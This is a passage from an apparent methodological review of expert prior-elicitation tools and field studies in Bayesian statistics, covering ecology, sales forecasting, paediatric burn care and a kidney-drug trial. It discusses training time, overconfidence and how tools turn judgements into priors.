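Two of the nine interviewees preferred the log scale, and one of them found that converting the prior only added complexity. The other seven strongly preferred the display that converted the parameter into pumps. One described working on the log scale as "performing mental gymnastics". Another had set a scale of 1 for β but did not expect either posture to multiply the pumps by three or five. This interviewee revised the prior after seeing it as a ratio.

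The display these seven interviewees liked best shows a parameter in familiar units, without sampling variation, so it is not simulated data. Much of the appeal of predictive displays to experienced modellers may therefore come from the units, which a parameter-based tool can also provide. However, the interviewees had already set a prior in the survey and saw it again at the start of the interview, so the later displays may have influenced them less than they would influence someone who had not yet set a prior.

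### Ecologists and described sites

Kadane and Wolfson distinguish general methods, which suit a whole class of problems, from application-specific ones, which are useful only once, and give examples of both. O'Hagan (1998) describes a similar contrast in *Eliciting Expert Beliefs in Substantial Practical Applications*. A water company needed its engineers' beliefs about a great many quantities affecting future investment, so the engineers had to be able to use a program routinely and without supervision. A one-off elicitation can instead be designed for the people taking part.

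In *Expert elicitation and its interface with technology*, Low Choy, James and Mengersen (2009) developed Elicitator, a general tool for logistic regression, with an application to rock-wallabies in mind. An ecologist sees descriptions of sites and gives a best estimate and percentiles for the probability that the species is present at each. The program fits a beta distribution to these judgements and shows it as a curve, a boxplot and a set of numbers. If she changes one, the others change too.

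The program then treats her answers as data in a regression. If Z is the probability of presence at site k, the model is

Z ~ Beta with mean μₖ and worth γₖ, where log(μₖ/(1 − μₖ)) = Xₖβ

Xₖ describes the site and β contains the coefficients that need a prior. Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for sites with slopes of 10, 20 and 30 degrees. A simple least-squares line through the log-odds rises by 0.11 per degree and gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.27 and 0.52. She can compare these with her own answers and revise them, or decide that the line does not fit what she knows. Conditional means priors use only as many sites as there are coefficients, so they produce no such discrepancies.

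The extra sites make the prior's width harder to interpret. In an ordinary regression, four times as many cases halve the standard errors. An ecologist knows no more after describing 40 sites than after describing ten, but an analyst who based the prior's width on those standard errors would credit her with four times as much knowledge. He would need to use the percentiles she gave for each site to correct this.

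Low Choy and colleagues describe how the tool works but do not report a trial of it. Most field reports do describe real sessions, but with only one method, so they can show that experts can complete it and where they hesitate, but not whether another method would have worked better. One exception is *Comparison of three expert elicitation methods for logistic regression* (O'Leary, Choy and colleagues, 2009), which compares three earlier methods on the habitat of the brush-tailed rock-wallaby. Two were predictive, one using maps and the other an interactive graph. The third used a questionnaire to ask experts directly about the effect of each habitat variable.

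The resulting priors agreed in some respects and differed in others. Low Choy and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the comparison, call the results "very different", which suggests that the choice of method can matter. But only two experts took part, and nobody had an independent record of their beliefs, so the study cannot show which prior best matched what either expert thought. The questionnaire was also quicker and, as Low Choy and colleagues describe it, asked only whether a variable increased, decreased or had no effect on the species' presence, so some of the difference may come from how much information each method collected. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on the expert's statistical knowledge and skill with maps, and on time and money.

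### Sales forecasts in five steps

Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, use data to find the centre of a prior and a direct question to find its width. In the first step, the expert places chips on a grid to show individual results, such as the turnover of each salesperson. A program fits a distribution to the chips, and in the second step she accepts it or moves the chips. The program keeps only the mean of this distribution. In the third step, she gives reasonable lower and upper bounds for that mean, and in the fourth she checks the resulting prior. The fifth step is to use the prior in an analysis.

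This division avoids PriorWeaver's main problem, because differences between salespeople no longer determine how sure the expert seems to be about their average. Everything now depends on what she means by "reasonable" bounds. The program makes a list of 120 numbers, in which her estimate appears 100 times and each bound ten times, and fits a skewed normal distribution to the list. If each bound is a distance d from the estimate, the variance is

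20d²/120 = d²/6

so the standard deviation is 0.41d, and about 98.6 per cent of the prior lies between the bounds. If she was only 90 per cent sure of them, the standard deviation should have been 0.61d, and the program would credit her with 2.2 times as many observations as her knowledge is worth. O'Hagan's taxi exercise suggests that people rarely draw such distinctions. She does see the curve before accepting it, but the curve is a density for a parameter.

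Before going into the field, Veen and colleagues tested the first two steps on nine university-trained adults, using a question about sport. All nine said the final distribution represented their beliefs accurately, but three had not understood what the chips meant in at least one version of the program. Experts' approval of a prior is therefore weak evidence that they understood how they produced it.

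Four experts at a staffing company then used these two steps to predict the distribution of five sales figures, including turnover and hourly margin. Their predictions resembled the company's budget. For example, all four experts' means for the hourly margin were above the budgeted mean, but by less than half the budget's standard deviation. This shows that the experts could express a forecast with chips, but it is weaker evidence that the method is valid, since people who work with a budget may remember it.

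In the most demanding test, four regional directors at a large financial institution used all five steps to predict average turnover per professional in the first quarter of 2016. The table compares their priors with the actual average of 2.29, on a scale that Veen and colleagues altered to protect business secrets.

| Director | Centre of prior | Standard deviation | Distance from the actual average, in standard deviations |
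|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

Veen and colleagues emphasise the fourth director's success. The other three directors' forecasts were too low, the third's by a wide margin, though that gap falls to 2.2 standard deviations once that director's uncertainty about the actual average is included. Because all four were forecasting the same quarter for the same company, their results are closer to one test than to four.

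The directors' reasoning is at least as informative as their accuracy. One director, placing chips for their own team, named individual professionals aloud. Another used the chips to represent regions when predicting the national result. A third skipped the chips at that stage and stated total turnover directly. The facilitators could use all of these answers by rescaling them. A program that required predictions about individual cases would have made the third director translate a figure they already had in mind, much like the economists whom Kadane and Wolfson exempted from predictive questions.

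### Drawing the recovery of burned children

Veen, Egberts and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the procedure to a harder subject in *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*. They asked 14 nurses and psychologists at Dutch burn centres how symptoms of post-traumatic stress develop in children during the year after a burn. The model gives each child a starting score and a yearly change, and the analyst needs priors for the averages of both. Each expert drew lines for ten imaginary children who together represented the patient population. The program averaged the lines, and the expert then gave bounds for the average starting score and the average change.

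The researchers could compare the priors with questionnaires from 100 children. On a scale from 0 to 100, the children's average score started at about 22.7 and fell by about 14.6 over the year. The experts disagreed even about whether scores would rise or fall. As a group, the nurses thought a rise was quite likely, while the psychologists gave it almost no probability.

The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the questionnaire result and several priors. Lower numbers mean closer agreement. Under the flat prior, every value on the scale is equally plausible.

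| Prior | Starting score | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.04 | 3.56 |
| Nurses combined | 8.19 | 5.88 |
| Psychologists combined | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| All experts combined | 2.72 | 2.63 |

Only three of the 14 individual priors were closer than the flat one for the starting score, and only two for the yearly change, mainly because most experts were much too sure. Expert 11 mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but this expert's prior put 99 per cent of the probability for the yearly change between 1.2 and 5.9, about 20 standard deviations from what the children reported. The program may have added to the overconfidence if it converted bounds as the 2017 version did. Combining the experts helped because their disagreements made the overall prior wider.

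Recordings of the sessions point to possible errors in the centres. Five nurses said that severe cases came to mind more easily, which would make their ten imaginary children worse off than the real ones. Only two of the seven nurses referred specifically to post-traumatic stress, and the others may have included distress about scars or operations. Three psychologists objected that recovery often does not follow a straight line. A question about an average slope might not have revealed this fault in the model. Three experts changed their answers after seeing the feedback. One nurse was sure of the direction but not of the numbers, and another repeatedly called the task hard.

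The comparison measures accuracy, although the children's answers may also be inaccurate, since their mothers reported more symptoms than they did. Still, it is a reason not to assume that specialists can produce representative data just because they see patients every day. Veen and colleagues did not ask the same experts to state the average directly, so nobody knows whether drawing the children made the estimates better or worse.

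### Stickers for a trial of 70 children

Parameter-based elicitation also works in the field, at least for parameters that doctors can interpret. Thall, Ursino and colleagues (*Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms*, 2017) needed priors for a French trial of two drugs for idiopathic nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease. The trial could recruit only about 70 children. The researchers wanted to know whether the safer drug, mycophenolate mofetil, was nearly as effective as cyclophosphamide, which can damage the bone marrow and gonads.

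After an explanation at a planning meeting, 17 physicians received a questionnaire by post. They used the roulette method, placing 20 stickers for each drug in bins five percentage points wide to show their beliefs about the probability of response. The analysts fitted a beta distribution to each histogram and averaged the physicians' priors. They rescaled the few histograms that had fewer than 20 stickers.

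Most of the fitted priors were worth between 30 and 70 observations, and each arm of the trial would have about 35 children, so a single physician's prior would carry between 46 and 67 per cent of the weight. On average, the physicians also expected the safer drug to work better than cyclophosphamide. In simulated trials where the true response rates were 20 per cent for the safer drug and 40 per cent for cyclophosphamide, one version of the method typically gave posterior medians of about 27 and 35 per cent. The priors had made the estimated difference less than half the true one.

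Thall and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the physicians' prior by repeating the analysis with weaker priors. They simulated a dataset resembling the trial's, with 14 responses among 35 children on cyclophosphamide and 16 among 35 on the safer drug. The probability that the safer drug is at most five percentage points worse was 0.92 with the physicians' prior and 0.77 when that prior's precision was cut to about a quarter. Readers can compare these results and decide how much they trust the physicians, but the comparison does not show whether 20 stickers correctly recorded the strength of the physicians' beliefs.

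The histograms also don't show how a physician's opinions about the two drugs are related. Thall and colleagues considered asking physicians about this but doubted that the relevant parameters would mean much to them. They instead obtained the values from a regression relating the fitted priors to the physicians' training and experience. Setting one of these values, a correlation, to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 made little difference to the results. In a trial where the link between the two opinions mattered more, a predictive question might help, such as how the physician would revise a forecast for one drug after learning that the other had done unexpectedly well.

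The statistician has a larger role in more recent parameter-based work. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* describes a London workshop in November 2024 on a complication of Crohn's disease. The experts had already answered a questionnaire about remission on placebo and seven therapies. Each then met a statistician, and together they adjusted the answers on a visual display until the priors reflected the expert's opinion. Such a meeting can correct misunderstandings that would go unnoticed in a postal questionnaire, but it also gives the statistician more chance to influence the result.

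### Curves for parameters without a meaning

Some models have parameters that no specialist could describe with stickers. The R package survextrap estimates survival beyond the end of a study, using a flexible curve called a spline for the hazard, the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given time:

h(t) = η Σ pₖbₖ(t)

The functions bₖ are fixed hump-shaped curves spread along the time axis, the weights pₖ determine how much each contributes, and η sets the overall level. The parameter σ controls how far the weights can depart from those that give a constant hazard. Jackson, in *Priors in survextrap models*, calls these parameters mathematical abstractions and recommends judging their priors by simulation.

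To set a prior for the level, the analyst can start from average survival. Suppose the best guess is 50 years and an average above 80 would be surprising. The program turns these figures into a normal prior for log(η). Because this prior is symmetrical on the log scale, it also implies a lower limit of 50 × 50/80, or about 31 years, which the analyst should check. The package's default prior is far vaguer, with a central 95 per cent interval that extends from the median by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in each direction.

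For σ, the program draws a set of hazard curves from the prior, 30 in Jackson's example. If they swing more than seems plausible, the analyst tries a prior that favours smaller values. The analyst can also check the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of each curve's hazard over time. With a Gamma(2, 5) prior for σ, the upper credible limit for this ratio is about 5. Jackson expects that finding a suitable prior will take trial and error. This should be less frustrating than it was with the parameter tool in the PriorWeaver experiment, because the analyst knows that σ controls how much the curves swing.

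Unlike simulated datasets, the simulated curves contain no sampling variation, so the analyst can see directly how strong the prior is. But judging the curves requires knowing what a plausible hazard curve looks like, and many doctors would find it easier to say how many patients will survive.

The package can also use that kind of answer. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 60 per cent of the patients alive at one date will have died by a later one, and she is 90 per cent sure that the figure is between 40 and 80 per cent. Jackson fits a Beta(9, 6) distribution to these answers and enters it as 9 deaths among 15 imaginary patients. If several experts answer the same question, he advises combining their opinions before entering them, because entering each as a separate group of patients would count the knowledge they share more than once.

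## Training time and the statistical knowledge experts still need

The physicians in the French kidney trial placed their stickers after an explanation at a meeting, while the experts in O'Hagan's 2014 workshop spent a whole morning on training, practice and evidence. Designers of predictive tools hope to need less time. According to Falconer and colleagues, Casement and Kahle suggest that their 2018 chart tool greatly shortens the expert's training, but this is only an expectation. No published study seems to have measured training time as an outcome for any predictive tool, including this one, so the evidence consists of course lengths, session lengths and counts of questions.

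### How long experts train and answer

SHELF workshops always include training. Most experts find medians and quartiles difficult and unfamiliar, so O'Hagan's *Probabilistic judgements e-learning* also offers them an online course to take before the workshop. Its five modules should take no more than two hours. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lists a similar tutorial as taking "a few hours".

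NICE DSU supports the body that assesses treatments for the English health service. Its *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes* contains an example protocol based on SHELF, in which experts learn to make probability judgements, learn what survivor and hazard functions are, and complete a practice elicitation. A survivor function gives the proportion of patients still alive at each time. So these experts need training even though doctors can count how many patients survive.

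A SHELF workshop takes one to two days and produces two to five distributions (Bedford, *Structured expert judgement key note*). The experts spend much of this time discussing the evidence and agreeing on a joint distribution, which a tool for a single expert leaves out. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan) describes a three-day course for the people who run the workshops. The course assumes only a very basic appreciation of statistical methods. *SHELF Training Schedule, September 2018* (O'Hagan, 2018) allots 25 minutes to practising the roulette method, after nearly four hours of other teaching.

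Participants in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues spent about 80 minutes on PriorWeaver and the roulette tool together. For each tool, they watched a tutorial video, explored the program until they felt familiar with it, set their priors, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Each tool therefore took at most about 40 minutes on average, including the training.

That is quick, but the participants already knew a good deal about statistics. On a five-point scale, they rated their familiarity at 4.0 for frequentist statistics (the ordinary kind, without priors), 3.6 for linear models and 2.7 for the concepts behind Bayesian analysis. A nurse who has never fitted a regression would need more training than a video. PriorWeaver also did not appear to save time in the experiment, since participants spent about as long setting priors with the roulette tool.

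Four participants found PriorWeaver more tedious and harder to learn at first than the roulette tool. Two others had never seen a parallel coordinates plot and asked for clearer introductory materials, including short tutorial videos, although they had already watched one. The questionnaire items most relevant to training covered whether people needed to learn a lot before starting, whether they would need technical support, and whether they understood the final priors. Xiao and colleagues do not include any of these items among the nine differences they report in their text.

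Low Choy and colleagues report that in the rock-wallaby work, the two predictive methods, which ask experts about data, required interviews of an hour or more, while the questionnaire was quicker. Falconer and colleagues also cite Kadane and Wolfson's view that predictive methods are more complex and take longer to carry out.

| Procedure | Reported time or effort | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
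| SHELF online course | Up to 2 hours | Designers' estimate |
| EFSA tutorial | "A few hours" | Course listing |
| SHELF workshop | 1 to 2 days for 2 to 5 distributions | General description |
| Predictive methods for rock-wallabies | Interviews of an hour or more | Report of field use |
| PriorWeaver and roulette tool together | About 80 minutes, with questionnaires and interviews | Reported session length |
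| 2018 chart tool | Much less training, no figure | Designers' expectation |
| Phoropter method | 100 choices, or 200 for a normal model with two unknowns | Design of the program |

At ten seconds a choice, 100 choices in the phoropter method would take about 17 minutes, plus practice. Nobody has published times for real experts.

Any saving in training time would matter most when many experts take part. If each of the 17 physicians in the kidney trial had taken the two-hour online course, they would have spent 34 hours on it in total. An analyst who spent two days building a tool that made the course unnecessary would have saved time overall. With only one expert and two quantities, building the tool would have taken more time than it saved.

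### Practising on charts from a single distribution

Before making choices in the phoropter method, the expert practices with the Rorschach procedure. The program simulates many datasets from one distribution and shows them side by side, so every difference between the charts is due to chance. The expert learns how much data can vary by chance and becomes less likely to mistake random variation for a real pattern.

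If an expert expects 67 recoveries among 100 patients, the program draws nine bar charts of data simulated with a recovery probability of 0.67. The highest and lowest recovery counts will typically differ by about 14. This stage has no fixed length, so she can ask for new sets or try other probabilities until she feels comfortable moving on.

Suppose a doctor who has not had this practice uses the 2018 chart tool to describe how far a drug lowers blood pressure. She believes the average fall is 10 points and individual falls have a standard deviation of 10. One histogram on her screen shows 100 patients simulated from exactly this model, in bars five points wide. The bar from 10 to 15 should contain about 19 patients and the bar from 15 to 20 about 15, but in roughly one dataset in five the second bar is taller. The same can happen on the other side of the average, so more than a third of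 such histograms have an odd bump beside the centre.

The doctor sees the bump, decides that real patients would not look like that, and picks a smoother histogram whose true average is 12. The program narrows its search around 12. At the end she says that her experience is worth 50 patients, and receives a prior centred on 12 with a standard deviation of

10/√50 ≈ 1.4

This prior gives only an 8 per cent chance that the average fall is 10 or less, although 10 was her best guess.

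A single screen of practice charts would probably have prevented the mistake, because at least one of nine histograms has such a bump about 99 per cent of the time. Rarer irregularities take longer to learn. One that affects one dataset in 20 is missing from 63 per cent of screens, and she would need 59 charts, or seven screens, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The phoropter method offers some further protection because its two charts share the same random numbers, so a bump in one also appears in the other, apart from small changes when values cross from one bar to the next.

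Experts learn about sampling variation from the practice charts, but not how to express uncertainty about the parameter, because the parameter is the same in every chart. The charts are also based on the expert's own guess. After looking at dozens of charts with around 67 recoveries, she may find 55 less believable than before, so practising on several other values seems wise.

### What the tools remove and what they leave

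Ouyang and colleagues point out that someone may be comfortable putting the chance of rain tomorrow at 20 per cent but uneasy about saying they are 90 per cent certain that this chance is between 10 and 30 per cent. The second statement gives a probability about a probability, and a prior for a success rate consists of such statements. Experts using predictive tools don't have to make them, but each tool requires a different task instead.

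| Knowledge | Roulette method for a parameter | 2018 chart tool | Phoropter method | PriorWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading histograms | A histogram of her own belief | Charts of data | Charts of data | Histograms, scatterplots and parallel coordinates |
| Sampling variation | Not needed to place chips | Needed to ignore accidents in a chart | Practised first, but she must then compare parameter values and not just datasets | Needed to make the rows vary realistically |
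| Probabilities or odds | Each chip is a probability | Not needed | Odds of 3, 25 or a million to one | Not needed |
| Effective sample size | Follows from the spread of the chips | She states it as a number | Follows from her odds | Fixed by the program at 50 |
| Relations between variables | She must know what a slope means | Only one variable | Only one variable | She must relate every variable in the model |
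| Judging the final prior | A curve for the parameter | Whether her number gives the right width | A curve for the parameter | Predicted outcomes and curves for the parameters |

The effective sample size is probably the hardest of these. Kahle, Stamey and colleagues summarise psychological research in *Facilitated Prior Elicitation with the Wolfram CDF* and report that people judge proportions best and variances worst. The width of a prior is a variance, so any tool that does not fix the width in advance depends on this difficult judgement. Their program has a slider that makes the finished prior stronger or weaker. The slider needs little explanation, but the expert still has to judge how strong the prior should be.

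Odds are harder to judge than they look. If an expert's belief about a recovery rate is centred on 0.67 and carries as much weight as 100 observations, she should find 0.67 a million times as plausible as the alternative only when the alternative is about 0.41. The phoropter method's typical step is 0.05, so she should hardly ever see a pair of charts for which that answer is right. Someone who has not learned what a million to one means may well press that button to mean "definitely not". The chain would then stay where it is, and the prior would come out too narrow.

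In their review, Falconer and colleagues think experts using the 2018 chart tool still need "partial statistical understanding" to produce a prior that matches their beliefs. They say the roulette method requires enough statistical knowledge to place the chips properly, and that adjusting a prior with sliders requires comprehensive knowledge of distributions. They are more optimistic about the 2020 method, in which experts judge computer simulations, because experts should understand the data in their own field. None of these judgements comes from a test of what users knew.

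Opinions also differ about the same program. Although users tend to consider roulette the easiest of MATCH's methods, Kahle and colleagues call its interface very simple but "surprisingly difficult" for first-time users. They were presenting their own program and report no trial of either program.

### Who chooses the model and the prior family

With all of these tools, someone must still choose a statistical model. In the 2018 chart tool, the user selects the distribution of the data, and the program selects the matching family of priors, such as the beta family for yes-or-no outcomes. In PriorWeaver, the user uploads a model that they or someone else wrote beforehand. Mikkola and colleagues note that the analyst usually chooses the prior family, often for mathematical convenience.

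The analyst's choice of model limits what the expert can express. Suppose an administrator knows that waiting times in a clinic are mostly short but occasionally very long, and the analyst has chosen a normal model. Every histogram will be roughly symmetrical. She may find all of them unrealistic, but none of the phoropter method's five answers lets her reject both charts. She could reject them in one version of the simulation method that Falconer and colleagues describe, in which the expert sees one simulated dataset at a time and judges whether it could be real. If she keeps answering no, the analyst has reason to doubt the model.

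Even when the model is right, an expert's answers may fit no prior in the chosen family, or more than one. Kahle and colleagues study a method in which the expert gives the most plausible value of a proportion and one percentile. If she says that 0.80 is most plausible and that she is 90 per cent sure the proportion is below 0.92, no beta distribution with a single peak between 0 and 1 fits. If she says that 0.35 is most plausible and that there is a 31 per cent chance of a value below 0.30, two such distributions fit, one about as informative as 2 observations and the other as 12. Both sets of answers sound reasonable, and an expert without statistical training could not be expected to foresee the problem.

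Software can also choose an unsuitable distribution. Falconer and colleagues give an example in which MATCH fitted a gamma distribution to an expert's chips for the probability of blood clots. A gamma distribution has no upper limit, and this one puts a 0.2 per cent probability on impossible values above 1. The error is small here because the expert thought clots were rare, but it would be larger for a common event.

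PriorWeaver chooses the best-fitting of nine distribution families for each parameter. One is the exponential, which in its standard form gives no probability to negative values. If the program chose it for a slope, the posterior would also give no probability to a negative slope, however much data was collected later. One participant asked to see more of how the program turned a dataset into priors. In the roulette tool, users chose among the fitted distributions themselves, which gave them more control but required them to know how the distributions differed.

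Bayesian Spectacles' *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation* describes elicitation as shifting influential decisions to a different level, because the result depends heavily on which method the researcher chooses. Predictive tools shift even more decisions, since the analyst also chooses how to turn data into a prior. Low Choy and colleagues expect whoever runs an Elicitator session to have enough training in the software, the elicitation method, and general concepts of statistics and probability. An expert who works alone with a tool has to trust the analyst's decisions.

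### Why a short session may be a hasty one

Completion time is easy to record but hard to interpret without some measure of the quality of the experts' answers. Mikkola and colleagues warn that most people cannot express their knowledge as probabilities but will give probabilities if asked, perhaps after very superficial thinking. A program that accepts such answers will appear efficient because they take little time to give.

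In the phoropter method, an impatient expert could click through 100 pairs of charts in about three minutes. If she always chose "equally likely", the program would accept every proposed move and the chain would wander at random. She would appear to know little, because her prior would typically be worth only a handful of observations. If she always chose a million to one in favour of the current chart, the chain would practically never move, and she would appear certain.

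PriorWeaver also makes haste hard to detect, because a user who fills in the charts carelessly gets a prior based on 50 rows per resample, just as a careful user does. Participants in the experiment stopped when they were satisfied, so the time they took depended on their standards as well as on the tool. The total time also did not show their trial and error with the roulette tool.

A better measure would be the time people need to reach a given standard. Researchers could let people train until the priors they give after seeing 20 and 100 patients differ in strength by about the right amount. Training times would then be comparable across tools. This would also show whether some people never reach the standard with a particular tool.

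The results would probably vary from person to person. Low Choy and colleagues quote Chaloner and Duncan's remark that "What was easy for one expert was hard for another." An average training time could hide such differences, for example if a tool suits ecologists who think in maps but confuses those who think in equations.

### Overconfidence after the question changes

Part of SHELF's training is meant to make people's probability judgements more reliable, so a tool that skips the training has to deal with unreliable judgements some other way. In research that Falconer and colleagues cite, experts gave intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time, but in the worst case only 65 per cent of them did. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 65 per cent interval extends 0.935 standard deviations either side of the centre, where a 95 per cent interval extends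 1.96. A prior built from such intervals would be worth too many observations by a factor of

(1.96/0.935)² ≈ 4.4

Asking experts about data does not remove this overconfidence and can make its consequences worse. The hospital specialist's knowledge of a response rate is worth 20 patients. If she is overconfident to this degree about the rate itself, her stated prior is worth about 91 patients. If she is equally overconfident about the number of responders among the next ten patients, she states a standard deviation of 0.83 patients when it should be 1.73. No beta prior fits her answer, because even someone who knew that the rate was exactly 0.3 should state 1.45. A program that chose the closest beta prior would treat her as practically certain of the rate.

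Invented data can also make a prior overconfident. Suppose the weights of real gym members have a standard deviation of 15 kg, but a PriorWeaver user creates 50 members whose weights have a standard deviation of only 7.5 kg. The prior for the average weight then has a standard deviation of 7.5/√50, or about 1.1 kg, which is as narrow as data from 200 real members would justify.

Falconer and colleagues conclude that graphical methods remain subject to the usual biases. In their example, a doctor who recently saw a patient with blood clots overestimates how common clots are. She would presumably also find charts showing many clots realistic. But they think methods that avoid probabilities remove one bias, the habit of spreading probability too evenly across categories. That seems plausible for pairwise comparisons, but an expert who sees five charts in order may still be drawn to the middle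 one.

Longer training might not correct overconfidence either. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* reports conflicting evidence for bias warnings and training, but consistent support for feedback and avoiding unnecessary anchors. Falconer and colleagues also mention a comparison in which SHELF's group method produced narrower distributions than mathematical averaging, possibly because the group was overconfident. Experts may therefore lose little by skipping the bias warnings, although they still have to understand the questions.

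Predictions have an advantage here because their outcomes eventually become known. Falconer and colleagues describe a technique that corrects an expert's new estimates by using her past estimates and the true values. Suppose only 12 of 20 past outcomes fell inside a doctor's 80 per cent ranges. Under a normal distribution, she should widen her ranges by about half, although 20 outcomes give only a rough idea of the correction. She would have no such record for a regression slope, because nobody ever observes its true value.
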